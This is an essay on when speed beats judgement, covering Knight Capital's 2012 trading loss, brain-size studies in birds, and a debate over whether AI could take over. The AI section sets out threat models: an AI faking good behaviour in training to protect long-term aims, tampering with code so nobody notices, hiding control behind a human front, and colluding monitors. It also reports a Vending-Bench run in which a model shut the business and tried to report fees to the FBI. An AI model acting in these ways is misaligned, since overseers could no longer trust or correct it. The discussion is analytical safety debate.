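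Games give a clearer view of the trade-off because someone wins. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, had small language models play the fighting game *Street Fighter*. They sped up one model by storing more of its numbers at lower precision, which also made its decisions worse, and played 40 matches at each setting against the original version:

| Response time (thousandths of a second) | Matches won |
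|---|---|
| 222 | 72.5% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 192 | 62.5% |
| 178 | 12.5% |
| 153 | 0% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the sharp drop in the rows below them could not. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so a model gains nothing by responding in less than 200 milliseconds.

In a trading simulation, Kang and colleagues found that speeding up a capable model raised its daily profit from 17% to as much as 27%. Speeding up a weaker model raised its daily loss from 3% to between 7% and 13%. The simulation covered two shares on a single day, so the exact figures mean little. The pattern is unsurprising, since a trader with bad judgement who gets to the market sooner makes the same bad trades at prices that would have benefited a good trader.

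When a fast actor does badly, it isn't obvious whether its decisions came too late or were wrong. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*. They trained a small program to imitate an expert script in a shooting game, then made the script wait as long as the program did before each decision. On one computer, waiting lowered the script's accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and the program's worse decisions lowered accuracy by a further 6.3 to 8.6. On a second computer with steadier timing, waiting no longer reduced accuracy, but the program's worse decisions still lowered it by 5.6 points, a loss that a faster machine could not have fixed.

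Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt on which each decision had to arrive within 0.4 seconds. When decisions came later than that, their quality made no difference.

A strategist can avoid some of this trade-off by doing the slow thinking beforehand. *Program Distillation* (2026) argues that speed and quality needn't conflict, because a slow but capable AI model can write its skill into a simple program that runs almost instantly. The weakness is that the program keeps relying on the assumptions it was written with.

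### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American markets regulator, describes how its automated system went wrong on 1 August 2012:

1. Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked.
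2. The eighth server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that told this program when an order was complete, and had not tested it since.
3. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old program. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server began buying and selling, and had no way of knowing when to stop.
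4. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running the old program too.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with roughly $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million.

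Knight's trading system was extremely fast, but the company was slow to correct it because people needed time to understand the problem. The system made another 1,500 mistakes every second they took. Their one quick correction made things worse because they had misread the cause; in Boyd's terms, they decided and acted without having oriented.

A much simpler precaution, an automatic cut-off, would have saved most of the money without anyone first having to work out what had gone wrong. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

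### How good does a quick correction have to be?

The arithmetic of delay assumed perfect corrections. Suppose instead that each correction removes only part of the error. To stop the error growing from one correction to the next, it has to remove at least a share 1 − e^(−λτ):

| Growth rate λ, per day | Correcting every hour | Correcting every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 63% |
| 4 | 15% | 98% |
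| 24 | 63% | practically 100% |

The strongest argument for speed is that a fast actor with a mediocre understanding can keep errors under control where a slow and brilliant one fails. If errors grow at a rate of 4 per day, someone who corrects hourly can be wrong about most of the problem and still keep up, while someone who corrects daily has to be almost perfect. When errors grow more slowly, the slow actor can still come out ahead. At a growth rate of 1 per day, removing 95% of the error once a day leaves 14% of it by the end of the day, while removing 10% every hour leaves 22%.

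Reacting faster makes things worse if an actor's corrections point the wrong way. If the error grows at a rate of 1 per day and each correction makes it 10% larger, an actor who corrects once a day ends the day with an error about three times its starting size. One who corrects hourly makes 24 of these corrections and ends with an error about 27 times its starting size.

Recovering faster helps when an actor has survived the damage so far and can tell whether its last correction helped, because even a poor guess then leads to a better one. Without that feedback, a quick actor just makes errors faster, and the most useful thing it can do quickly is stop. The SEC found that Knight Capital's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

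## Do bigger brains help animals survive in changeable environments?

A quick correction helps only if it is roughly right, which takes some intelligence. Animals offer evidence on whether the benefits of that intelligence outweigh its drawbacks, because species with very different brains have lived through the same winters for thousands of generations.

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain is worth the energy it uses because it lets an animal change its behaviour when conditions change. A bird whose usual food disappears under snow might find another food or remember where it hid some in autumn. The benefit has to be large, because brains use a lot of energy. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that an animal can't reduce its brain's energy supply even when it is starving.

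The energy a brain uses is the basis of a rival account, the expensive brain hypothesis, in which the food supply limits how large a brain can grow. If this limit matters most, species that face a lean season every year should have smaller brains. In a third account, the social brain hypothesis, large brains evolved mainly to keep track of companions and rivals, so the weather matters much less. The first two accounts make opposite predictions about unpredictability, because a changeable environment makes intelligence more useful in the first and harder to sustain in the second.

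### Tests on birds

People have often released birds in places where they aren't native, and many of those populations died out. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues studied more than 600 such introductions and found that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also tended to invent more ways of feeding in their home regions.

*Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) compared adult death rates in 303 wild populations of 224 bird species and found lower rates in species with larger brains for their body size. A cockatoo's brain, for example, is three to four times as large as that of a grouse of about the same weight, according to Harvard Gazette's *big brains better for birds* (2007).

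A clever bird might live longer anywhere, so living longer doesn't show that brains help more when conditions change. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, tested whether they do, using volunteers' yearly counts to measure how much the populations of 126 North American land bird species rose and fell. Large-brained species kept fairly steady numbers in every climate. The numbers of small-brained species fluctuated more in more variable climates, so the difference in stability between the two groups was larger there.

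This is the best evidence from animals that unpredictability increases the benefit of intelligence, but it is modest. All the traits in the analysis together explained only about 22% of the differences in stability. When Fristoe and colleagues accounted for how crowding limits population growth, they could use only 27 species, and the result was borderline statistically significant.

### Lean seasons and primate brains

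Primates give more support to the expensive brain hypothesis. Janneke van Woerden and colleagues found that lemurs and their relatives have smaller brains in more seasonal habitats. They also found that, among the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia, species whose estimated energy intake varied more over the year had smaller brains. But the intake of large-brained species varied less than the seasonality of their habitats would suggest, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so brain size had no overall link to habitat seasonality in these monkeys and apes.

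*Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* also found no such link, either across all primates or within their main groups, including the lemur group, where van Woerden's team had found one. In frogs, the energy demands of a larger brain seem to outweigh its benefits, since *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* reports smaller brains in more seasonal places.

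A 2025 study of primates, *Slowly but Surely*, found that more young survive to adulthood in large-brained species, even though they take longer to grow up. Brain size had about twice the effect of body weight. Like the 2007 study of birds, though, it concerns survival in general and doesn't show that large brains help more in changeable places.

### Why comparisons between species are fragile

Related species are not independent evidence. Suppose one large-brained bird settled in a cold region long ago and left 20 descendant species, all large-brained and all living there. Counting them as 20 separate cases would make one coincidence look like strong evidence. Biologists correct for this with a family tree, but the tree is uncertain, so Fristoe and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1,000 plausible trees.

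Body size causes another problem. Larger animals have larger brains, so researchers measure how far a brain is above or below the size expected for the body. In birds, expected brain weight rises roughly with body weight to the power 0.59. A species that became 20% lighter while its brain stayed the same would therefore appear to have a brain 14% larger than expected, without being any smarter. Brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence, even when it is measured correctly.

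Large brains may also have evolved before birds moved to variable environments, the reverse of what the hypothesis suggests. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, found larger brains in more variable environments across more than 1,200 species, but couldn't establish whether the brains or the move came first. Fristoe and colleagues reconstructed the likely sequence for 1,288 non-migratory species. Large brains were generally no more likely to evolve in variable places than in stable ones, but large-brained birds were more likely to colonise variable places. Parrots and hornbills evolved large brains without any apparent history of harsh or variable climates. A large brain can therefore be useful in a changeable environment even if it didn't evolve in response to one.

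The anthropologist Richard Potts made a similar argument about human origins. He proposed that increasingly variable climates favoured flexible ancestors over those suited to one habitat. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) accepts that the climate became more variable, but points out that the periods Potts identified came too early to explain later changes such as the start of farming.

Results can also depend on which data researchers choose. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, studied the group of birds that includes crows. They found no link between brain size and one published measure of environmental variation among 59 species. When they used another measure, they found larger brains where conditions varied more, but that measure covered only 46 of the species, so the change of sample may explain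 part of the difference. *Whatever you want* (2019) describes inconsistent results as the norm in studies of primate brains.

Evidence on the social account is just as mixed. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, found that brain size across 1,886 species was related to how birds forage and develop, while the effects of social life were inconsistent with the social brain hypothesis. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) found something similar in octopuses, squid and their relatives. But *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) found larger brains in the more social of two populations of one species. Because it compared only two populations, some other difference between them, such as their predators, could explain the result.

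### Two ways to survive a northern winter

Grouse seem to contradict the cognitive buffer hypothesis, because they live all year in some of the most changeable climates on Earth but have some of the smallest brains of any birds for their size. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, asked whether grouse were just an exception.

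Among 1,280 non-migratory bird species grouped by climate, from warm and steady to cold, seasonal and unpredictable, relative brain size followed roughly a bell curve in most regions. In the coldest and most variable regions, both large and small brains were more common than chance would explain, and medium ones were almost absent. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions didn't show this gap, which suggests that winter causes it.

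The large-brained group is the more common and includes crows, owls and woodpeckers. Many large-brained northern birds survive the winter by storing food, foraging in groups or switching between ways of feeding. The small-brained group eats buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are plentiful even in deep snow, so finding food takes little ingenuity. However, digesting it takes a large gut. In *Big brains or big guts* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2019), Fristoe explained that gut tissue, like brain tissue, uses a lot of energy, so an animal with limited energy can't easily maintain a lot of both. The small-brained birds also have large bodies, which help them endure cold and hunger, and they lay many eggs.

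A simple example shows how both strategies could succeed while a compromise fails. Suppose a severe winter comes every fourth year and the population grows in the other three:

| Type of bird | Killed by the severe winter | Growth in each other year | Population after four years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small brain, breeds fast | 60% | 40% | 110 |
| Medium brain, medium breeding rate | 55% | 25% | 88 |
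| Large brain, breeds slowly | 20% | 10% | 106 |

Medium-brained birds breed much more slowly than small-brained birds, and their brains don't protect them enough in severe winters to make up for it. If severe winters killed only half as many birds of each type, all three populations would grow, which may be why medium brains are common in milder climates. Fristoe and Botero suggest an explanation of this kind, but they didn't measure death rates for medium-brained birds, which are almost absent from the harshest regions.

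Their evidence for the trade-offs is also uneven. They had breeding data for only 272 species, and the link between large brains and better food was no longer statistically significant when they calculated relative brain size another way.

In the example, a small-brained bird is three times as likely as a large-brained one to die in a severe winter, yet the small-brained population does slightly better. Intelligence can therefore improve an individual's chance of survival without improving its population's, so the answer depends on which of the two is meant. In the variable far north, a species can do without a large brain only if it has some other strength. Small-brained birds in the tropics include small species and slow breeders, but such species almost disappear in the far north.

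### When is flexible behaviour worth having?

In *Adaptive plasticity*, a chapter of his 1996 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith examined when an animal should adjust its behaviour to circumstances rather than always act the same way. Flexibility helps only if the world varies in ways that require different responses and the animal has cues that predict which response will work.

In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024) calculated when prey benefits from using a cue to detect predators. Prey that always stays on guard wastes energy on safe days. Prey that relies on a cue saves that energy, but it sometimes misses a predator, and its senses use energy too. The cue is worth using if the energy saved outweighs these two losses together.

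Suppose that being on guard on a safe day costs 1 unit, being off guard on a dangerous day costs 20, and the senses cost 0.1 a day. If the cue is equally accurate on safe and dangerous days, it has to be at least this accurate to beat the best fixed habit:

| Days with a predator nearby | Best fixed habit | Accuracy the cue needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never on guard | 92% |
| 5% | Always on guard | 56% |
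| 10% | Always on guard | 72% |
| 50% | Always on guard | 96% |

Even a poor cue helps an animal choose between two habits that are about equally good, but only an excellent cue can improve on a fixed habit that is nearly always good enough. Turner and colleagues add that an animal can make up for poor senses by favouring the safer mistake, for example by fleeing at the faintest rustle.

People often use "unpredictability" to mean either more variety in what happens, which makes intelligence more useful, or less reliable cues, which make it less useful. Similarly, learning is useful when conditions differ between generations but stay steady enough within a lifetime for an animal to use what it has learned.

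The bird studies can't separate these effects. Fristoe and Botero's scale combines average temperature, the difference between seasons and how regularly the seasons repeat. A winter that comes every year is harsh but predictable, and birds that store food in autumn rely on that regularity. Large brains may therefore help northern birds because their environment varies in a fairly regular way, rather than because it is hard to predict.

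### Brains against a live opponent

Unlike an opponent, winter doesn't change in response to birds learning to cope with it. Grouse and ravens also mostly eat different foods, so their survival in the same forest doesn't show which would win if they competed for the same food.

Experiments with predators come closer to a real contest. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, researchers bred guppies for larger or smaller brains and put them in streams with predators. Breeding for brain size avoids much of the doubt about ancestry and cause. Large-brained females survived 13.5% longer than small-brained ones, while brain size made no difference to males. The evidence that the sexes differ is weak, because the direct test of that difference wasn't statistically significant.

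A 2025 experiment, *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, tested guppies bred for a larger telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain. Their shoals decided faster how to avoid a predator, but the predator was a model and couldn't adapt to them.

*Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* examined 486 small birds in Finland, where pygmy owls turn to birds when their main prey is scarce. Birds with larger heads were better at avoiding the owls, but only when the risk of attack was high. The study can't rule out that these birds were simply better fed.

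None of these studies also varied the predator's intelligence, so they show how much a better brain helps against a given opponent, but not what happens when both sides get smarter.

Large brains seem to give mammals little protection from people. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (2026) found that species with larger brains faced a higher risk of extinction, including from hunting and farming. Hunters may target these species, which also tend to breed slowly and so take longer to replace their losses. The flexibility that helps an animal survive a bad winter may not be enough to protect it from people, who are more flexible.

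An opponent can also make intelligence less useful without being very intelligent itself. Some harmless caterpillars look like snakes, which makes a bird's eyesight a less reliable guide to what is safe to eat. Predators can use disguise too. In the example with predators nearby on 10% of days, if disguise reduced the cue's accuracy from 80% to 70%, the prey would do better to ignore the cue and always stay on guard.

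## Is the advantage of advanced AI confined to short time horizons?

People hold power over other animals partly because they are much more flexible, and some researchers fear that advanced AI could hold similar power over people. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that this is unlikely because AI's advantage will be greatest in work with quick results and will fade in long-range planning.

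Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science within a few decades. They also accepted, for the sake of argument, that someone might build an AI able to plan over years, but they doubted that it would defeat people who use AI for all shorter-term tasks.

Their argument depends on the time horizon, the span between a decision and the outcome by which people judge it. A bridge design has a short horizon, even if the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A company's strategy for the next decade has a long one, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. The argument runs like this:

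1. The further ahead anyone forecasts, the larger the error, until a simple baseline does as well as any other method.
2. Extra processing power therefore gains less and less as the horizon lengthens, and eventually gains nothing.
3. Companies and countries involve many people who are hard to predict, so their leaders often have to plan beyond the range where cleverness helps.
4. AI's main advantage over people is in processing information, so AI will help most with work that people can judge soon after it is finished.
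5. People can use AI for that work too.
6. So an AI that plans for years will have no decisive advantage over people with short-horizon AI.

The fifth step matters because an AI trying to take control would face future humans with powerful AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman conclude that a takeover could happen only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than any other AIs in several key fields.

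Barak and Edelman compare two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief could then check whether it rose. An AI chief would be worth having only if it found strategies that nobody could explain so briefly, as when a chess program gives up its queen because of thousands of possible continuations. Barak and Edelman think that unexpected events make such strategies much less useful outside games, and that company boards wouldn't follow them blindly.

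A more accurate planner's relative lead grows with the length of the plan. Suppose a plan works only if 20 predictions in a row come true. A planner with a 90% chance of getting each prediction right has a 12% chance of success, and one with a 95% chance has a 36% chance of success. With 50 predictions, the chances of success are 0.5% and 8%. Both planners usually fail, though, so either would do better to adjust along the way.

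Barak and Edelman also think that AI will be hard to train for long-range planning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will reach a reward that comes after 100 actions 37% of the time. It will reach one that comes after 1,000 actions only 0.004% of the time, so it will have almost nothing to learn from. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems mainly on short tasks.

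### Do leaders need exceptional intelligence?

As evidence from human careers, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
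| Chiefs of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chiefs of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chiefs of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Some argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. They add that, given how much chief executives are paid, firms would probably hire cleverer ones if it helped.

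Readers on LessWrong, where Barak and Edelman also posted the essay, thought this was weak evidence. People selected for several qualities at once average lower on each than people selected for that quality alone. Suppose boards pick the most suitable man in every thousand, and test scores correlate with suitability at 0.25. The chosen men would be 3.4 standard deviations above average in suitability but only 0.84 on the test, which is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large firms.

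Intelligence would still help in this example. A chief whose test score was ten standard deviations above average, but who was otherwise typical, would be 2.3 standard deviations more suitable than a typical chief. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds that far beyond the human range. Barak said he couldn't rule out a large benefit from superhuman intelligence, but that there was no evidence for one.

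The table also shows that chief executives' average scores rise with the size of the firm, which fits his argument poorly because larger firms probably require decisions that affect more people over a longer time. Doctors' high scores may partly reflect medical schools' heavy reliance on grades in choosing students, whereas boards don't choose chief executives that way. The Swedish data suggest that cognitive tests capture only part of what makes a leader, but they can't show that more intelligence eventually stops helping.

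### Growth that doesn't settle down

The weather ten years from now will still be ordinary weather, so the historical average is a good guide to it. One critic on LessWrong objected that economies differ from the weather. If a chaotic system stays within a limited range, the probabilities of its future states eventually settle into a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on where it started. But an economy's resources and technology keep growing and are still far from any physical limit, so the critic saw plenty of room for an AI to plan further ahead than people can.

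A simple comparison shows why this matters. Suppose one forecaster knows that a shop's sales are 10% above normal and that half of any such excess disappears each year, while a rival just predicts normal sales. The same forecaster also knows that an economy will grow by 3% a year, while the rival expects 2%. The two forecasts differ by these amounts:

| Years ahead | Shop's sales | Size of the economy |
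|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 30 | practically nothing | 34% |

Knowing more about the shop soon becomes useless, but knowing the growth rate becomes more useful the further ahead one looks.

Barak answered that people can divide the future into a trend and noise. The trend doesn't settle down, but a simple rule predicts it about as well as anything can. The rest is noise in the long run, which misleads complicated rules more easily than simple ones. Simple rules have done well in forecasting competitions, which gives this answer some support.

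The critic still disagreed, arguing that fast processes steer slower ones, so a planner can work back from the slow change they want to what to do now. For example, a government that wants more engineers in 20 years can build universities today without predicting any student's career.

Barak's answer also concerns only prediction. A rule that predicts the average growth of an industry does not make any firm grow faster than its rivals. A firm that makes slightly better decisions every month can end up far ahead after 30 years without forecasting more than a month ahead. So even if AI's advantage were confined to short horizons, it could still determine who dominates in the long run, unless people can keep up by using equally good AI.

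### Can people with AI helpers keep up?

Barak and Edelman mention a discouraging precedent in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero made programs much stronger, presumably because the people would add nothing.

Chess has a short horizon, so this doesn't contradict their argument. But running a company involves thousands of short decisions as well as a few long ones. If AI makes the short ones better without human help, a human chief executive who has to approve them only slows the firm down while errors grow. If the chief executive stops checking them, the firm is close to being run by AI. One LessWrong reader asked how easily a human with an AI adviser might turn into an AI with a human attached.

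Trust could help the human-led firm, because customers and partners might avoid an AI-run firm. However, an AI could conceal its control by having a person pose as the firm's leader, and many people would probably accept that role for money or status.

Other critics pointed out that winning a conflict may require seeing only slightly further than the opponent. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the Allies used it to land in Normandy. German commanders, who had fewer weather reports from the Atlantic, thought the weather made an invasion unlikely. The Allies saw a day or two further ahead than the Germans, and this advantage came more from better observations than from better reasoning.

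An AI might not need a long plan to take over. Even if it couldn't outplan people over ten years, it could use its advantage in hacking now, see what happened, and then choose its next step. Chaos control works the same way, through a series of short forecasts and corrections.

Barak replied that attackers and defenders would both use AI to look for software flaws, so neither side would necessarily gain. He and Edelman also hoped that AI would help people write far more software with a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended. The critic who had raised economic growth objected that such a proof is reliable only if its assumptions are true. An attacker could exploit a hardware fault that the proof did not cover, and "secure" is much harder to define exactly outside software, for example in protection against engineered diseases.

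### Could short tasks produce long-term aims?

People can rely on short-horizon AI for defence only if it does what they ask. Barak and Edelman argue that training on short tasks will consistently produce a long-term goal only if that goal helps with those tasks. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word. It could have earned a high total score by writing "blah" for ever, because the next word is easy to predict after about ten repetitions. It didn't because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

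Another LessWrong critic described two ways in which a long-term goal could help with short tasks. In the first, a company judges an AI's code by how well it runs in the first hour, which rewards code that hides errors and complaints. Months later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that no one will ever notice. In the second case, it would have to care about what happens long after its task is over.

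In the second, training happens to give an AI some long-term aim. The AI works out that its developers will change this aim if it performs badly, so it performs well. Many long-term aims would lead to good behaviour in training for this reason, so good results on short tasks wouldn't show that an AI has only short-term aims.

Edelman, writing on LessWrong as benedelman, expected businesses to act once such problems hurt their profits, and decision-makers to listen once the problems hurt people. He conceded that another of the essay's suggestions, extracting safe short-term components from a long-term system, would probably be extremely hard.

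Barak, who later joined the alignment team at OpenAI, said in 2026 that AI models so far do the tasks they are given and don't pursue an agenda of their own. This is why companies can use one copy of a model to monitor another, even though a human twin supervising the other's exam might help them cheat.

If each of five monitors independently misses a harmful act 20% of the time, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. But if they shared an agenda, all five could stay silent. Barak would worry if models began to show the same persistent goals in every role, or if companies replaced many separate agents with a single one that knew everything its users told it. His observations of current models are weaker evidence about a future model capable enough to hide its aims from monitors.

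### A week's work is not a week's foresight

AI researchers often use "time horizon" differently from Barak and Edelman. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, uses it for the length of task a model can finish. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explains that a model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

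*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes by this measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach tasks of a full working year in about another 20 months.

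A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. If failures were equally likely in every hour of work, a model that finished half of its 40-hour tasks would finish 80% of 13-hour tasks, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

Barak and Edelman's argument is about how far ahead people have to look to judge a decision, which can be very different from how long the work takes:

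| | Result clear at once | Result clear after years |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of work | Correcting a line of code | Voting on a merger |
| Months of work | Rewriting a large program in another language | Founding a new field of research |

METR's original tasks belong mostly in the middle column, because a computer can check the answers. The rapid progress on them shows that AI can do more than brief jobs, but it doesn't show that AI can forecast or plan years ahead. The progress also weakens Barak and Edelman's point about training, since developers have evidently found ways to build systems that carry out very long sequences of actions.

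The task-length figures are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could make the task lengths too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The time a task takes is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes.

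Models also do worse on companies' own work. Faisal cites an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who estimated that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were about 5 and 11 hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

### Where AI research still needs people

METR has begun to test work that a computer can't check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks for their November 2026 update. In one task, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

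OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming for running finished models. Both kinds of work give fairly quick results, so the time it takes to see an outcome probably doesn't explain the gap.

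In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, so they didn't have to wait years for feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol still achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

These results suggest that AI's weakness in 2026 has at least as much to do with originality and judgement as with distant outcomes. This matters because training could remove a weakness in judgement but not a limit that comes from chaos. AI's judgement already seems to be improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

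In a separate report two months earlier, OpenAI said that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and chose which ideas to pursue. This resembles the firm Barak and Edelman describe, which has a human chief and AI engineers. But a company may keep people in charge for reasons of safety or trust, so the arrangement doesn't prove that people make better long-range decisions than AI would.

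### Running a simulated business

The closest test of an AI chief executive so far is *Vending-Bench* (2025), though its task is much simpler than running a large firm. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried the task finished with about $840.

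But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model forgot orders or misunderstood when deliveries would arrive, and then rarely recovered. In one run, Claude decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures generally did not begin when the models ran out of memory for earlier events.

Andon Labs released a harder version in late 2025 that simulates a year. Gemini 3 Pro, then the best model, finished with about $5,500, while the company estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Newer models are much more capable, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still lists running a business among the things AI struggles with.

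Even the year-long version is a weak test of foresight, because sales figures arrive every day and the model can correct a bad price within a few days. It measures whether a model can keep making sensible short-term decisions for a long time. That is a large part of running a real business, but a chief executive may also have to choose a factory site years before knowing whether customers will want its products.

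### How far ahead can AI forecast?

Forecasting contests come closer to testing Barak and Edelman's first two steps. The two cite Philip Tetlock, whose superforecasters predicted world events unusually well. He advises forecasters to work on questions of intermediate difficulty, because extra effort isn't worthwhile when a rule of thumb will do or when nobody can beat chance.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with people on questions about future events. Its score is based on the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The institute estimated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026 if the trend continued.

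Forecasting contests can't yet show whether AI's disadvantage, or any future lead, shrinks as the forecasts reach further ahead. ForecastBench includes questions about events three, five and ten years ahead, but it began in 2024, so nobody can score even the three-year forecasts before 2027. Researchers could ask a model about past events instead, but they would have to make sure it hadn't learned the answers in training.

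Human forecasters' accuracy on world events falls towards chance three to five years out, which fits Barak and Edelman's argument. But this could be because the events are unpredictable or because people have missed useful patterns. If AI forecasters eventually beat people on six-month forecasts but still did no better than a simple baseline on five-year ones, that would be much stronger evidence for a limit that applies to any intelligence.

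### One conversation against eight weeks

Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation. They compared manipulation to persuading a dog to give up a bone, or a child to give up a toy. A LessWrong reader replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting a dog to give up a bone, because they can distract it or offer it something better.

Later evidence went against Barak and Edelman. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Human experts had evidently not reached the limit of persuasion, even though neither they nor the AI could predict exactly how a listener would respond.

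Persuading people slowly and secretly seems much harder than persuading them openly in one conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

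The short-term approach had a powerful effect and the patient scheme had almost none, as Barak and Edelman would predict, but the difference may not be due to duration alone, because the two approaches also differed in openness. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up and couldn't make its case as directly. An open campaign over eight weeks might have done much better.

The result makes it less plausible that an AI could take over by gradually changing what people believe without their noticing. But a persuader that can move opinion by 21 points in one conversation has little need to work gradually if it can talk to enough people before a vote. The main protection would then be that opponents can use AI persuaders too, as Barak and Edelman expect, and reach the same people in time.
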